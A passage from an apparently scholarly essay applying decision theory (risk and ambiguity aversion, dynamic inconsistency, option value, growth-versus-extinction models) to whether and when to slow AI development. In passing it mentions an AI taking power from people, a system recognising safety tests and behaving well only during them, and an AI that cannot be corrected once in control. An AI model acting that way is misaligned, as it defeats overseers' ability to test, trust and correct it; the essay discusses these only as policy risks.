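where R expresses the person's attitude to risk. If R(q) = q, each weight is just the outcome's probability. Pettigrew considers someone with R(q) = q^1.5, who would value an even chance of 100 or nothing at 0.5^1.5 × 100, or about 35.

Pettigrew gives a long happy future a probability of one in 100,000 and an equally long miserable one a probability of one in 10 million. The misery is as bad as the happiness is good. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1%, and nearly all the rest goes to futures of middling value. Expected utility favours preventing extinction, since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. For the risk-averse person, though, the weights are

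happy: (1/100,000)^1.5 ≈ 3 in 100 million

miserable: 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5 ≈ 15 in 100 million.

The worst future now counts about five times as much as the best. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so this person would prefer not to prevent it. Pettigrew does not recommend acting on this result, and expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject one of the assumptions.

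The result holds under large changes in the probability of extinction, but some changes in values reverse it. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good, the same person would want to prevent extinction. For a slightly more risk-averse person, with an exponent of 1.6, it would have to be more than eight times as good. An argument about the fate of humanity shouldn't depend on such a small difference in risk aversion.

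Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. For example, a lead hiker, roped to seven others and unable to consult them, must decide whether to attempt a dangerous ascent. Three of the group would rather go down. It seems she should turn back, and Pettigrew concludes that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak goes further and treats a high degree of risk avoidance as the default for moral choices, especially those that mainly affect future people.

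Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the hiker's duty more simply, as a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also covers a doctor who doesn't know a patient's attitude to risk but performs a risky, worthwhile operation with the patient's consent. They add that future people's attitudes may depend on what we choose. Suppose a woman could have a cautious child now, with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a different, daring child later who would certainly be satisfied. If she has the cautious child, then by that child's attitude to risk, she should have waited. If she waits, then by the daring child's attitude, she should have gone ahead, so either choice turns out to be wrong.

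Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical reply is that someone who fears a miserable future should work directly against tyranny, war and other causes of misery. If two policies reduce the chance of misery equally, it is better to choose the one that makes good futures more likely than the one that makes extinction more likely. They also argue that attempts to hasten extinction would probably make misery more likely. They count rushing toward dangerous AI as one such attempt, since the AI might take power from people without killing them. The argument from misery is therefore no reason to prefer fast AI, but it does show that a cautious person should ask whether a policy makes survival worth having as well as more likely.

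### Many small risks

The example treats fast AI as a single choice, but companies release AI systems one at a time. The three systems discussed earlier each stayed within a 2% limit on danger but together exceeded it. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has argued that precautionary principles in general have this kind of problem, because they can't guide anyone who hasn't decided how many choices to consider together. Vredenburgh applies this to AI, arguing that because the threshold for precaution is usually vague, a system slightly more advanced than the last never seems to cross it.

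Suppose that each release has an independent chance of one in 10,000 of causing a catastrophe.

| Number of releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 39% |

A regulator who takes precautions only when the chance of a catastrophe is above 1% would approve each release on its own but not 500 of them together, because together they would raise that chance almost to the top of the range for p in the original example. Vredenburgh points out that the principle doesn't settle whether to judge the releases separately or together. She expects politicians to judge them separately, given how they have handled climate change.

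Maximising expected utility works better here than applying the precautionary threshold. Suppose each release brings a benefit of 0.05. Its expected loss is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1, twice the benefit, so an expected-utility maximiser would reject the first release. The regulator with the threshold would approve all 500, for a total benefit of at most 25 and an expected loss of about 49. A precautionary rule can therefore permit more danger than ordinary cost-benefit reasoning.

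Judging the whole series at the start doesn't entirely solve the problem. After 400 safe releases, the next 100 add only a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the regulator may see no reason to stop at 500 as planned. Thoma argues that people who ignore dangers they have already survived will often fail to carry out a precautionary plan. A regulator who always ignores them can go on approving releases forever, though doing so is natural because a danger that has passed can't hurt anyone.

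Safe releases are some evidence that the next one will be safe, though less if each system is more capable than the last. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* imagines a doctor who warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an experimental drug. The patient takes it and is fine, and the doctor then warns against a higher dose. If this continues, the doctor looks more foolish after each dose, even though a high enough dose may kill the patient.

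Some people hope that a serious but survivable accident will lead governments to ban powerful AI before it is too late. Vredenburgh doubts that such an accident would come in time. She compares the slow build-up of AI risk to banks running down their cash reserves. For years a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile. Regulators now use stress tests to look for such weakness, and she thinks researchers should develop similar tests for societies that depend on AI. She also objects that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would be using the accident's victims as a mere means.

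Delays can add up in the same way. If ten years of delay adds 0.7% to the chance of a catastrophe, a three-month postponement adds less than 0.02%, which few people would worry about. But forty in a row make up the ten years. A government that judges hundreds of releases as one series should judge its postponements as one series too, and say in advance what would end them.

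## Can a person who avoids ambiguity be exploited?

A preference for known odds can look reasonable in a single choice but cause problems over a series of choices. Critics of ambiguity aversion argue that someone who follows it one choice at a time may end up worse off, whatever happens, than if she had chosen differently, and that a clever dealer could make money from her. The criticism matters for AI because a government that slows AI down has to decide repeatedly whether to continue, and it learns more between decisions.

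### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities, even when the evidence is thin. Suppose a person can say only that the chance of some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, is between 10% and 80%. Someone offers her bet A and, right after she answers, bet B.

| | H is true | H is false |
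|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

She knows from the start that both offers are coming, she cares only about money, and she learns nothing about H between the offers. If the chance of H is p, the bets have expected values of

A: 15 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 15 − 25p

B: 15 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 25p − 10.

Over her range of probabilities, A's expected value runs from $12.50 down to −$5, and B's from −$7.50 up to $10. Since each bet is good on some priors and bad on others, it seems she may refuse A and then refuse B. She would then get nothing, although taking both would have given her $5 for certain. Someone with an exact probability p could not make this mistake, because at least one of the bets would always be worth taking. A is worth taking if p is below 60%, and B if p is above 40%.

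Some defenders of ranges of probabilities accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, held that nobody is obliged to rely on the same probability in two separate decisions. The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of such a bet, and he replied that "cowards may be rational."

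Maxmin expected utility, which ranks options by their worst expected value, does better here than Elga first thought. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) concedes that someone who follows this rule and looks ahead will take both bets. If she refuses A, she will later refuse B too, because its worst expected value is −$7.50, and she will end with nothing. If she accepts A, she will later accept B, because B turns a position worth −$5 at worst into a certain $5. Since $5 is better than nothing, she accepts A. A maxmin chooser therefore refuses both bets, and misses the certain $5, only if she treats each bet as the last decision she will make.

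### Paying for a bet that was free

Maxmin choosers have more trouble with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. They prefer a $100 bet on black-or-yellow, which has an expected value of about $67, to the same bet on red-or-yellow, whose expected value could be as low as about $33.

Someone now draws a ball and tells her truthfully that it is not yellow. Her bet will pay only if the ball is black, and the one she turned down would pay only if it is red. If the urn holds b black balls, the chances are

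black: b/(30 + b), which is between 0 and 2/3

red: 30/(30 + b), which is between 1/3 and 1.

Her own bet is now worth nothing in the worst case, and the other is worth about $33. She would pay up to that amount to switch. Suppose the dealer asks for $5.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes red-or-yellow at the start | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Takes black-or-yellow and keeps it | $0 | $100 | $100 |
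| Takes black-or-yellow, then pays $5 to switch if the ball is not yellow | $95 | −$5 | $100 |

Switching never leaves her better off than taking red-or-yellow for free at the start, and it leaves her $5 worse off unless the ball is yellow.

A dealer can also make a certain profit from her, whatever the colour of the ball. Suppose she owns the bet on red-or-yellow and pays $5 to exchange it for the bet on black-or-yellow. If the ball is not yellow, she pays another $5 to change back, and ends up with her original bet and $10 less. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay $100, so she has wasted $5.

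This is dynamic inconsistency, which means making a plan and then preferring to abandon it when information arrives that one knew might come. She knew from the start that she might hear the ball was not yellow. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use a similar example against all theories that treat the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem as rational and explain them by a taste for known odds. They take their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, who helped found the field they are criticizing. On this test, a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after someone explained it to her without adding new information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that someone who made the choices in the table's last row would be very embarrassed by such an explanation.

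Maxmin is not the only rule with this problem. Suppose a person always carries out her plans and ignores outcomes that can no longer happen. Once she knows the ball isn't yellow, she doesn't care what her bet would have paid on yellow. Her plan for what to do if the ball isn't yellow therefore can't depend on the yellow payments either. This is the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's usual choices violate. According to *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* (2021), anyone who is not neutral toward ambiguity has to give up either consistency over time or the habit of ignoring outcomes that can no longer happen.

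### Paying not to know

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person with exact probabilities never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she decides. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y ten white ones. A marble is drawn from an urn chosen by a fair coin toss. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. To someone who doesn't know the urn, the bet is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. If she learns the urn first, she can take the bet when it is X and decline when it is Y, which is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. Evidence lets her choose the best option for each result instead of one option for all of them, and she can always ignore it.

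This result no longer holds for maxmin if the urns are changed slightly. There are still ten black marbles and ten white ones, with ten marbles in each urn, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. The chance of black is still exactly one half, because any extra black marbles in one urn are missing from the other, so the bet is still worth 1. But if she learns that the coin toss selected X, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because X could contain any number of black marbles from zero to ten. The same is true if the coin toss selected Y.

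Statisticians call this dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe it as "a uniform loss of precision", because every possible result widens the range. Their earlier paper, *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993), investigates when it happens. It happens only when the evidence might be connected to the question in a way the person can't specify. Here, the name of the urn might be strong evidence about the colour of the marble, but she doesn't know which colour it makes more likely.

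After dilation, the bet's expected value ranges from −1 to 3. A maxmin chooser who is told which urn it is will decline the bet and get 0, whichever urn it is. If she looks ahead, she sees that not knowing is worth 1 to her and knowing is worth 0, so she would pay almost 1 not to be told. Elga credits Seidenfeld with showing in 2004 that maxmin can require someone to pay to avoid information.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein find it especially odd that ambiguity aversion can lead people to avoid information. The concept was introduced to deal with a lack of reliable information, so they argue that it should, if anything, make information more valuable. They say a statistician who prefers not to look at all the data should feel embarrassed.

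Suppose a treatment works for exactly half of all patients. A free blood test would sort them into two types, but nobody knows which type responds. One patient is content to take the treatment at even odds. She refuses the test because the odds could be anything once she knows her type, and she expects to be too frightened to take the treatment. But the result would give her no reason to think the treatment less likely to work for her than before, so refusing the test protects her only from her own reaction to the result.

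### Looking ahead

A person who knows how she will react can allow for it. The economist Robert Strotz recommended in the 1950s that people choose the best plan among those that they will actually follow. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, applies this to an urn like Ellsberg's. In the colours and prizes used here, the chooser has two options:

- The safe option pays $50 if the ball is red or black and $100 if it is yellow.
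- The flexible option pays $100 if the ball is yellow. If it is not, she hears so and then bets $100 on either red or black.

The best plan is to take the flexible option and bet on black, which wins on exactly 60 balls and is worth about $67. But she foresees that she will prefer red once she knows the ball isn't yellow. The flexible option would then be the same as a bet on red or yellow, which could be worth as little as $33. The safe option is worth at least $50, so she takes it.

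Because of her foresight, no dealer can now lead her into buying something she turned down when it was free. But she gives up a plan worth $67 for one worth $50, and she would pay up to about $17 for someone to hold her to the better plan. The same foresight makes her refuse information.

Siniscalchi argues that a person who avoids ambiguity can sensibly refuse information if we compare whole decision problems instead of single bets, because she dislikes the choice she would make after hearing it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may reasonably throw away the cigarettes, since nobody can get rid of a craving by reasoning. But they think a person who foresees trouble from the way she handles uncertainty should change how she handles it.

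This reply is strong against someone whose range is wide only because she is cautious by temperament. It is weaker against someone whose evidence doesn't support a narrower range, because she can't narrow it just by deciding to. But she could still change the rule she applies to the range, and that rule causes the conflict.

### Keeping to the plan

She could instead refuse to act on her later change of mind. Elga mentions the philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, who defend resolute choice, the view that rationality can require people to follow a plan even when it does not particularly serve their desires at the time. They point out that people who keep to their plans sometimes satisfy their desires better than people who don't. A resolute chooser plans to bet on black, hears that the ball is not yellow, and bets on black anyway. She gets the full expected value of $67 and never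 pays to switch.

A person who sticks to her plans also has no reason to refuse information. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye notes that evidence adds to the plans a person can make. Without a weather forecast, she can take an umbrella or leave it. With one, she can still do either regardless of the forecast, or she can make her choice depend on it. Ye argues that more evidence is always preferable for someone who is certain to follow whichever available plan was best beforehand. In the marble example, she can learn the name of the urn and still bet on black, which is worth 1, the same as if she hadn't learned it.

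Elga doubts that a plan can have this authority. Sally, who cares only about money, refuses bet A and plans to accept bet B. When B arrives, accepting or refusing it has the same consequences as if she had never been offered A. If breaking the plan doesn't upset her, Elga sees no more reason to keep it than to obey a rule against breaking mirrors. A resolute chooser can answer that people with Sally's attitude miss the $5, unlike people who keep to their plans. Elga's side will reply that this is a good reason to want to be resolute, but doesn't show what Sally gains by accepting B now.

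Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that a resolute chooser lets money already spent affect what she does. Suppose she can bet on red or black after learning whether the ball is yellow, and beforehand she can buy an extra $100 prize for yellow. With the prize, her best plan is to bet on black, which is worth $67 less the cost of the prize. Without it, her best plan is to bet on red, which is worth $33. So she buys the prize at $30 and later bets on black, but at $40 she doesn't buy it and bets on red. In both cases she chooses between the same two bets after learning that the ball is not yellow, yet her choice depends on whether she paid for a prize she can no longer win.

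She can say that the extra prize and the bet on black were two halves of a hedge, and that she is completing it. That explains why she made the plan, but hardly why she should complete it now that one half of the hedge is worthless.

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have proposed that people adjust their beliefs to fit their plans. To make betting on black acceptable after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, the bettor would have to discard every prior on which the urn holds fewer than 15 black balls. With at least 15, black and red both have a worst chance of one third. If she had not bought the extra prize, she would keep those priors. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that her view of the urn would then depend on whether she had bought the prize, even though her evidence about the urn is the same either way. Elga makes a similar complaint about the idea that acting narrows a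 person's range of probabilities. On that view, someone unsure about the weather must become confident that it will rain if she puts on a rain poncho, and confident that it won't if she puts on a suede jacket instead.

### Limiting the set of priors

Some sets of priors never produce the conflict. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that a chooser who follows maxmin at every stage is consistent over time if and only if her set of priors is "rectangular" and she updates each prior by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of the views it allows about what she will learn next and the views it allows about what follows.

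Ellsberg's urn does not fit this description. The chance of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red among the other balls can be anything from 1/3 to 1, but each determines the other because there are always exactly 30 red balls. If there are no yellow balls, the chance of red among the rest is 1/3, and if there are 60, it is 1.

A rectangular set has to include every combination, such as no balls being yellow and all the rest red, or two thirds being yellow and only a third of the rest red, which makes the overall chance of red 1/9. The bet on black-or-yellow now has a worst value of $0, while red-or-yellow still has a worst value of $33, so she takes red-or-yellow from the start and never wants to switch. This makes her consistent, but only by ignoring the one thing she knew about the urn, that a third of the balls are red. She also no longer chooses black-or-yellow,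 the choice that ambiguity aversion was supposed to justify.

The restriction does less harm when the stages are separate. A farmer may be unsure about this year's rain and next year's, and know of no link between the two. But people expect to learn about future AI systems from today's, and a set that ignored known links between them would lose much of the value of that learning.

### Judging the choices together

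Refusing either bet A or bet B looks acceptable on its own, but refusing both is plainly worse than taking both. So perhaps a person should judge the whole series of choices as well as each choice in it. Elga discusses a version of this idea, which he adapts from Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson, in which a series can be irrational even though every choice is rational.

He rejects it because of Sally. Refusing B would complete an irrational series if she had already refused A, but not if B were the only offer. Yet the two situations are alike in everything she cares about. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that he assumes too much about what rationality requires of a series of choices. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's usual choices are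 rational, but holds that people facing ambiguity should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity. Which choice is robust depends on the context, so Nehring thinks robust choices can legitimately break standard consistency rules.

When someone knows that both bets are coming, as Sally does, the most natural advice is to judge them together. She would then compare $5 with nothing. This advice helps less when people can't tell which choices belong together, which was already the difficulty with releasing AI systems one at a time. It also doesn't tell a person what to do if, partway through a series, she no longer likes the way she planned to finish it.

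### Is it irrational to refuse free evidence?

Bradley and Steele want to keep ranges of probabilities without paying to avoid information. They recommend a rule, more permissive than E-admissibility, that rejects an option only if some other option beats it on every prior. Under this rule, a person who learns the name of the urn may either bet on black or decline, since neither is better on every prior.

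They imagine the set of priors as a committee to see how this affects the value of evidence. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in Y. Mrs Black would like to learn which urn it is and then bet only on X, a plan she values at 1.5. But she doesn't control what the committee will do after learning. If it bets only on Y, she values learning at −0.5. Paying to stay ignorant is worth slightly less than 1, so she can't be sure which choice is better.

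Bradley and Steele prove that this holds generally. Good's theorem guarantees that, for each member of the range, learning is at least as good as not learning if the later choices follow that member, and the permissive rule always allows those choices. So refusing evidence is not certain to be better under any member, and looking at it is always acceptable, though refusing is sometimes acceptable too. They conclude that a sound rule may permit people to refuse free evidence but should never require it, and that no plausible rule for ranges does better.

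This is a reasonable compromise, but it gives up much of what made maxmin useful. The permissive rule allows either fast or slow AI, so a government that adopts it to avoid paying to stay ignorant can't cite it as a reason to slow down.

Evidence can also have drawbacks even when it costs no money. Bradley and Steele mention a person about to read *Murder on the Orient Express* who would rather not hear who did it. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her, because the information would spoil the book. The theorem also doesn't fully apply to AI tests that take months or show outsiders how to misuse a system, and a government can refuse such tests for those ordinary reasons.

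### A pause that ends when tests are passed

Suppose a government pauses work on the most capable AI systems and promises to end the pause if the systems pass a set of safety tests. The government follows maxmin and doesn't know how strict the tests are.

- If the tests are strict, the systems have a 60% chance of failing, and a pass leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe.
- If the tests are lenient, the systems have a 10% chance of failing, and a pass leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe.

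Ending the pause is worth as much as fast AI in the running example, which is 89 if the chance of catastrophe is 1% and 45 if it is 5%. The government could instead continue the pause until the systems are entirely safe. Suppose this is worth 50 after a pass but 20 after a failure, since a failure means many more years of work.

| | Strict tests | Lenient tests | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests: plan to end the pause after a pass | 47.6 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
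| Before the tests: plan to continue even after a pass | 32.0 | 47.0 | 32.0 |
| After a pass: end the pause | 89.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| After a pass: continue | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Before the tests, the government prefers to promise that a pass will end the pause, but once the systems have passed, it prefers to break the promise. It started with two worries that partly offset each other, because strict tests might hold AI up for years but lenient ones might let a danger through. After a pass, only the second worry remains. A government that thought strict and lenient tests equally likely, and maximised expected utility, would keep the promise, because after a pass it would value ending the pause at about 58.5 and continuing it at 50.

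A government that foresaw its change of mind might avoid running the tests. It would know that testing leads to a longer pause whatever the results, and that a longer pause is worth only 32 at worst. It would instead choose a policy that needed no tests and was worth 40 for certain, if one existed, even though its original rule would be worth 42.5 if it could commit to that rule.

So ambiguity aversion could cause either failure, but only under certain conditions. If continuing the pause were also worth 50 after a failure, the government would have preferred from the start to continue whatever the result, and it would never have made the promise.

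The remedies have the same drawbacks as before. A law could end the pause automatically once the system passes its tests, or leave the decision to an independent agency. Either would keep the government to its plan, but an automatic rule could also release a system after testers discovered something unforeseen, such as that the system had recognised the tests and behaved well only during them. Extending the pause for that reason would not be dynamically inconsistent, so the law would need to allow it as an exception, and a nervous government would be tempted to use the exception too freely.

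It would be better to reduce the ambiguity first. Researchers could run the tests on systems they had deliberately made dangerous and count how many passed. The count wouldn't settle how the tests perform on more capable systems, but it would narrow the gap between the strict and lenient cases, which causes the reversal. If a pass from lenient tests left a 4% chance of catastrophe instead of 5%, ending the pause would be worth 56 at worst, and the government would keep its promise.

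### How likely is real exploitation?

Literal exploitation of the kind in the urn example is unlikely. A dealer would have to find someone who avoids ambiguity, know roughly how strongly she avoids it, control the order of the offers, and hope that she doesn't anticipate the next one. If she noticed the trick, she could escape it by looking ahead. Nobody sells governments bets on an AI catastrophe. People who could be exploited this way may also be rarer than the theory implies, since most people in the experiment by Kocher and colleagues were close to neutral about ambiguity.

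Manipulation is easier to imagine. Once the systems had passed, a campaign group that wanted the pause to continue, or a rival company that had fallen behind, could stress how lenient the tests might have been. Neither would have to lie, because the government already considered lenient tests possible. They would only have to draw its attention to that worst case at the right moment.

A government can also harm itself, even if no one exploits it, when it pauses AI development, pays for tests and then ignores the result. Developers who had worked to pass would have less reason to cooperate with the next set of tests. But elections, lobbying and staff changes also make governments break their promises, probably far more often than ambiguity aversion does.

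Exact probabilities protect against exploitation less than the argument implies. If a department's official puts the chance of some event at 5%, the department will pay up to $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. If a successor with the same evidence puts the chance at 2%, the department will sell the ticket for as little as $2, losing up to $3 whether or not the event happens. Neither official uses a range of probabilities or dislikes ambiguity. To avoid such losses, a government would have to keep its probabilities fixed until new evidence arrived, even when its officials changed.

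## Is waiting worthwhile even without ambiguity aversion?

A government that knows the odds exactly and has no special dislike of risk can still have good reason to postpone advanced AI if going ahead can't be undone and people may learn something useful by waiting.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published this argument in 1974, and Claude Henry reached it separately in the same year. It applies to decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. A government that waits a year can still build, but it can't get the wilderness back after building. If people might learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth, deciding later may be the best option, and a comparison between building now and never building leaves it out.

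This example uses the values from the choice between fast and slow AI and assumes everyone agrees that the next AI systems have exactly a 5% chance of being dangerous. Building dangerous systems causes a catastrophe.

| Plan | Systems are safe (95%) | Systems are dangerous (5%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 80 | −1,000 | 26 |
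| Wait, learn which it is, build only if safe | 80 | 0 | 76 |

Waiting for the answer is worth 31 more than building now. The delay reduces the value by 19, but being able to act on the answer adds an option value of 50. A government that considers only building now and never building will build now, because never building is worth 0 and building now is worth more.

The argument depends on the choice being irreversible. If the government could switch off a dangerous system after losing only 100, building now would be worth 90, so the government should build at once and stop if anything went wrong.

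Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on how much people lose by it. If success later is worth 80, waiting for even a perfect answer is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above about 2%. But if the delay lasted a year and people discounted the future by 2% a year, success later would be worth 98, and waiting for a perfect answer would be worthwhile at any chance above about 0.2%.

Real tests are imperfect. At a 5% chance of danger, a test that never rejects a safe system has to catch only 38% of dangerous ones to make waiting worthwhile. But if a test caught 90% of dangerous systems and also rejected 40% of safe ones, and the government abandoned every system that failed, waiting would be worth about 41, less than building now.

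### When waiting gains nothing

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which discusses work by the economist Joshua Gans, concludes that the case for a pause depends on people learning during it. If they would learn nothing, they should go ahead unless they are "really worried". In the example, that means putting the chance of danger above about 9%, where building becomes worse than never building. Below that, a delay that neither teaches people anything nor makes the systems safer is a waste.

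Hesitation can also do harm before any rule takes effect. Gans (2024) cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to extend product liability.

Waiting also fails when people can learn only by building. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing from learning by waiting. For example, a trial of 200 patients will probably miss a harm that affects one in 10,000, however long the trial lasts, so a regulator worried about such harms needs more patients. If a drug instead causes cancer after twenty years, the regulator has to wait, because no cancers will have appeared this year however many people take it.

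Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the similar objection that safety work may be most useful just before someone builds a dangerous system. If so, the best plan may be to get close to dangerous AI and then stop. But people would have to recognise when they are close, and they would lose much less by stopping a little early than a little late.

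Finally, along with the dangers from rivals and other catastrophes, delay carries the risk of losing options. A government that waits to restrict AI may lose the ability to do so. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), this could happen if AI hardware spreads, algorithms keep improving, or someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model. Option value then supports preparing now to restrain AI, even if the restraint itself can wait.

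Some people also worry that progress will leap forward when a slowdown ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limiting the computing power used in training has this effect only if the limits end suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. A government that still controls the limits can make their end less sudden by lifting them gradually.

### Adopting AI gradually

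Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose many sectors can adopt a productive new technology. People may misuse the technology, and society learns about that danger over time. The best adoption path is gradual and usually convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. Firms that don't bear all the damage they cause won't follow this path by themselves. Applying the same regulation to every sector helps but generally isn't enough, so a government might, for example, restrict AI in power grids for longer than AI in translation.

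Surprisingly, they find that faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. If the expected harm from using the technology today exceeds the benefit, doubling both doubles the expected net loss. Expecting AI to become extremely powerful can therefore be a reason for slower adoption as well as for faster adoption.

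In this model, people learn as time passes, whether or not they use the technology, so they lose no information by holding back. That assumption favours going slowly, and it fits dangers that researchers can study in a laboratory better than dangers that appear only when millions of people use a system.

### How much danger is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves learning out and asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but adds a yearly chance δ of ending the world. After T years of AI, expected welfare is proportional to

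e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where c₀ is consumption today and u is utility. The first part is the chance of surviving and the second is how well off the survivors are. People should continue as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6.

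With growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk, another year of AI costs 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and adds 10%, so people should use AI. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12%, so they should shut it down immediately.

At a 1% risk, people should stop once they are rich enough for v to reach 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which economists often represent with a number γ. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value.

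| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At γ = 1, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, so people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. At γ = 2, utility has an upper limit. On Jones's figures, life today has a utility of 6 and life with infinite wealth would have a utility of 7, so someone offered infinite wealth in a single gamble should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, or about 14%. At γ = 3, the most they should accept is about 8%.

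People who agree about all the facts may still disagree about AI because some are richer than others. At γ = 2, someone with average American consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% for growth of 10%. Someone with half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only about 0.8%, so a worldwide policy can't satisfy all three.

Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up". The model also treats all the growth and risk as if they arrived at once, so T measures how intensively people use AI, not how long they wait. But it shows why people might want to wait. At γ = 1, the best policy changes from 40 years of AI to none when the yearly risk rises from 1% to 2%, so it would be worth a lot to find out which figure is right before starting.

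Curvature matters less if AI makes people live longer. Extra wealth is worth less as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, and they are in the same units as the years extinction would take away. The arithmetic behind Bostrom's 97% implies that someone with 40 years left should accept up to a 50% chance of death if safe AI would give them 80 years instead. Discounting lowers this limit because the extra years come last. At 2% a year, it falls to about 31%.

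The effect of discounting is less obvious for whole societies. In Jones's simple model, the discount rate doesn't affect the answer, because future generations would lose their lives in a catastrophe but would also enjoy the higher consumption if all went well. Jones finds that even people who care a great deal about the future may accept large risks of extinction if AI greatly reduces mortality. Caring about the long term therefore doesn't automatically favour caution, though it does make a short delay less of a loss.

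Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over society's main decisions. In the best case, the AI shares human goals and the economy grows roughly 20–30% a year, the historical growth rate of computing power. In the worst cases, the AI causes extinction, either immediately or after a period of apparent success. They ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept for this growth, and how much the planner would pay to reduce the risk.

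They find that the planner would pay a great deal for safety even if the risk were low. If nobody could reduce the risk to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all. This preference can reverse only if utility has no ceiling, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. Jones's figures, which imply that the average American's life is worth about $10 million, suggest why. At that value, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth about $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of consumption.

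Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world should spend much more on AI safety research, which isn't the same as slowing AI. If that spending could make AI safe enough in time, nobody would need to wait. But they also think that people must align an AI capable of taking control with human goals on the first critical attempt, because nobody could correct it after it took control. If they are right, people have to learn the most important lessons before anyone builds such an AI.

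### When should a delay end?

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky surgery. According to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Bostrom's models generally support a delay of at most a few years for the sake of people now alive, even if the initial chance that superintelligence kills everyone is 99%. How long to wait depends on how fast the danger falls.

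Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if that year's safety work reduces the danger by more than the yearly risk that safe superintelligence would have removed. Suppose the danger starts at 20% and research removes a quarter of what remains each year. The danger then falls by 5 percentage points in the first year, 3.75 in the second, and about 2.8 in the third.

| Yearly risk from waiting | How long the delay should last | Danger that remains |
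|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (individual death, Bostrom's figure) | 3 years | 8.4% |
| 0.75% (individual death, Carlsmith's figure) | 7 years | 2.7% |
| 0.1% (other existential catastrophes, Carlsmith's figure) | 14 years | 0.4% |

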